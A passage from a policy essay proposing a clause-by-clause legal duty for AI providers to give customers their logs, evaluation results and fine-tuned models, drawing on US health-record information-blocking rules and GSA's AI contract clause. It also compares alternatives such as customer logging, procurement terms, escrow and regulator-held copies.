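*Patients have a recognised claim to their data.* HIPAA generally lets people obtain their own medical records, so a hospital that refuses is withholding them from the person they concern. *Digital Health Data and Information* (2019) refers to "custody rather than ownership" of the data and leaves open whether anyone other than the patient can own them. No single person has a similar claim to all of an AI log. One entry may contain a claimant's bank details, the office's instructions and a record of what the provider's filter did, so a rule has to specify who can see each part.

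*Public money gave regulators leverage over record vendors.* The government subsidised certified software and ties some Medicare payments to its use, so vendors need certification to sell to most hospitals. No comparable programme appears to pay organisations to use certified AI. A regulator would therefore need either direct legal powers over AI providers or the leverage of the government's own purchases.

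The subsidy that gave the government leverage may also have made one kind of blocking more profitable. Brookings' *Electronic health record vendors take patient data hostage* (2015) argued that vendors could charge outlandish prices for exchanging data because doctors could cover them with federal incentive payments. It predicted that fees would fall if the payments stopped.

*A health record describes a patient, while an AI log describes a provider's product.* The provider therefore has a stronger claim to trade secrets in the log, and more to lose if somebody reads it. In the US, ONC has kept the ban on blocking patients' data, but its HTI-5 final rule of October 2026 ends the requirement for labels on predictive tools. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urged federal health officials to reconsider the change while it was a proposal, according to HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to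 Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026). This is only one case, but it suggests that a duty to disclose information about products may be easier to repeal than a duty to share patients' records.

### A duty for AI providers, clause by clause

The duty sketched here borrows from the health rule and from GSA's March draft.

| Clause | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any company that, for payment, stores a customer's AI records or runs its fine-tuned model |
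| Forbidden conduct | Any practice that the company knows, or should know, is likely to interfere with access to the records, or with their export or use |
| Logs | Each request and answer, with the time, model version, settings and any filter action, kept for as long as people can appeal |
| Evaluation results | The customer's own tests, with the test cases, answers and scoring rules, plus any provider test that the contract relies on |
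| Fine-tuned models | The training data and recipe, and the adapter if the base model is open; for a closed base, six more months of access to the old model |
| Trigger | Any request by the customer; also a final export on termination, model retirement, insolvency or government order |
| Format | An open, documented format from which another system can rebuild the records |
| Fees | Free export; hosting after the end date at a price based on cost and agreed in advance |
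| Exceptions | Privacy, security and trade secrets, entry by entry, with written reasons within ten business days |
| Enforcer | A regulator that can order a quick release and impose fines; customers can also sue |

The wording on knowledge follows the definition in ONC's *Information Blocking Bootcamp 101* (2025), which holds vendors to a stricter standard than hospitals. An AI provider should meet the vendors' standard because it knows its own systems. A developer that only publishes its weights for download wouldn't have to do anything, since it holds none of the customer's records.

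Suppose the benefits office's provider announces on 1 March 2028 that it will retire the office's model on 1 September. The office already downloads its logs every month. After the announcement, it also gets a final export with the latest logs, the test results and the training recipe. The base model is closed, so the office gets no weights, but it can keep sending claims to the old model until 1 March 2029. If a claimant appeals in October 2028, the office can rerun the claim on the old model with a different address. It can also run its test claims through both systems before it relies on the new one.

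Insolvency would be worse, because the provider might have nobody left to run the model, despite its duty to keep it running. The monthly downloads would still limit the loss of logs. An office with 40,000 claims a year would lose the logs for at most about 3,300 claims, or about 110 if it downloaded its logs every day.

If the government ordered the office to stop using the provider, the extra six months of access would probably end. The rule should still allow the final export unless the order expressly forbids it, because reading an old log isn't the same as continuing to use the model.

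### How an exception could leave nothing to export

If the rule let providers withhold anything that "could reveal security measures or trade secrets", a provider could remove the filter actions, the settings, the exact model version and the training recipe. It would still have complied in full, but the office would receive only its claim files, its instructions and the model's answers, all of which its own software already had.

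Exceptions similarly weakened GSA's drafts. Under the June revision, contractors did not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), but the government still owned custom models. An agency could therefore have owned a fine-tuned model without a clear way to obtain it.

The revision also exempted AI that was "incidental" to the main purpose of a purchase but did not define the word. A company hired to process benefits claims might have argued that its screening model was incidental to the service. GSA later replaced this test. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's summary, the final version covers purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data. But it excludes "technical system-level generated information"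 from the outputs it covers. A provider could try to argue that a record of what its filter did belongs in that category.

Exceptions can be narrower than this and still protect providers. Under the health rule, a vendor can refuse an outside app that poses a specific security risk, but if it refuses apps merely because they compete with its own products, HHS OIG counts each refusal as a violation. Similarly, an AI provider could keep secret the exact rule that triggers its filter, but it would have to disclose that the filter acted and which part of the claim file it hid. If the two sides disagreed about an entry, an outside assessor could read it in confidence and decide.

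### Other ways to keep the records

A legal duty is not the only option, and some of the alternatives need no new law.

| Alternative | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logging by the customer | Keeps inputs and outputs whatever happens to the provider | Misses anything the provider doesn't reveal |
| Procurement clauses | Can cover tests and access to models before a change | Depend on the buyer's bargaining power |
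| Escrow | Can keep a model available after insolvency | Expensive to run; adds a copy that thieves could target |
| Copies held by a regulator or assessor | Survive a careless customer or a failed provider | Put many people's data in one place |

Customer logging should come first because it is cheap and the office controls it. It also reduces what a law would need to require of the provider. If the office already has the claim files and the scores, the provider only has to supply what the office can't record, such as filter actions, and keep the old model available for a while. Small organisations may still need help setting up the logging, protecting the files and checking that nothing is missing.

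Procurement clauses can go further. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends that public buyers require exportable logs, audit access, continuity plans and credible exit arrangements. GSA's March draft, released soon after the government's break with Anthropic, contained several such terms. It gave agencies the right to run their own benchmarks on the system. It also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide access to a replacement model at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one for major versions, and at least 15 days before for minor ones.

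Thirty days is a short time for the benefits office. Two caseworkers, each spending 35 hours a week on the task, would need nearly three weeks just to settle the correct answers for its 1,140 test claims. If the office already had those answers, it could spend the 30 days comparing the two models.

Alston & Bird reported that the June revision of GSA's clause kept a data portability requirement and required 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced a model. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting terms of service. Agencies can test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can stop using it at any time. If an agency ends a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value, and the agency pays the rest.

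The clause also regulates matters unrelated to switching providers, such as the factual accuracy of a model's answers and foreign control of its developer. Some opposition to the drafts was therefore not about exporting records. A dispute over one of these subjects could also delay or weaken the portability terms. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations and can rescind it without going through Congress.

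Private buyers could copy parts of it. Zava (2026) recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that buyers get notice of a model change together with access to the new model and the right to test it, but warns that private buyers shouldn't assume they have GSA's bargaining power. The main argument for a law is that it would give a small office on standard terms rights it could never negotiate.

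Escrow is most useful for fine-tuned models, since customers can store their own logs without it. It is reasonable for a court or hospital that may need to rerun serious decisions years later. For most customers it is probably too expensive, because somebody has to keep suitable hardware and software working.

Copies held by a regulator would help when both the customer and the provider have lost their records. They would also create a large store of sensitive data, and a government regulator may not be independent enough when another part of the government runs the system. The regulator could instead store only the log's daily hashes while the office keeps the log, but it couldn't use the hashes to restore the log if the office lost it.
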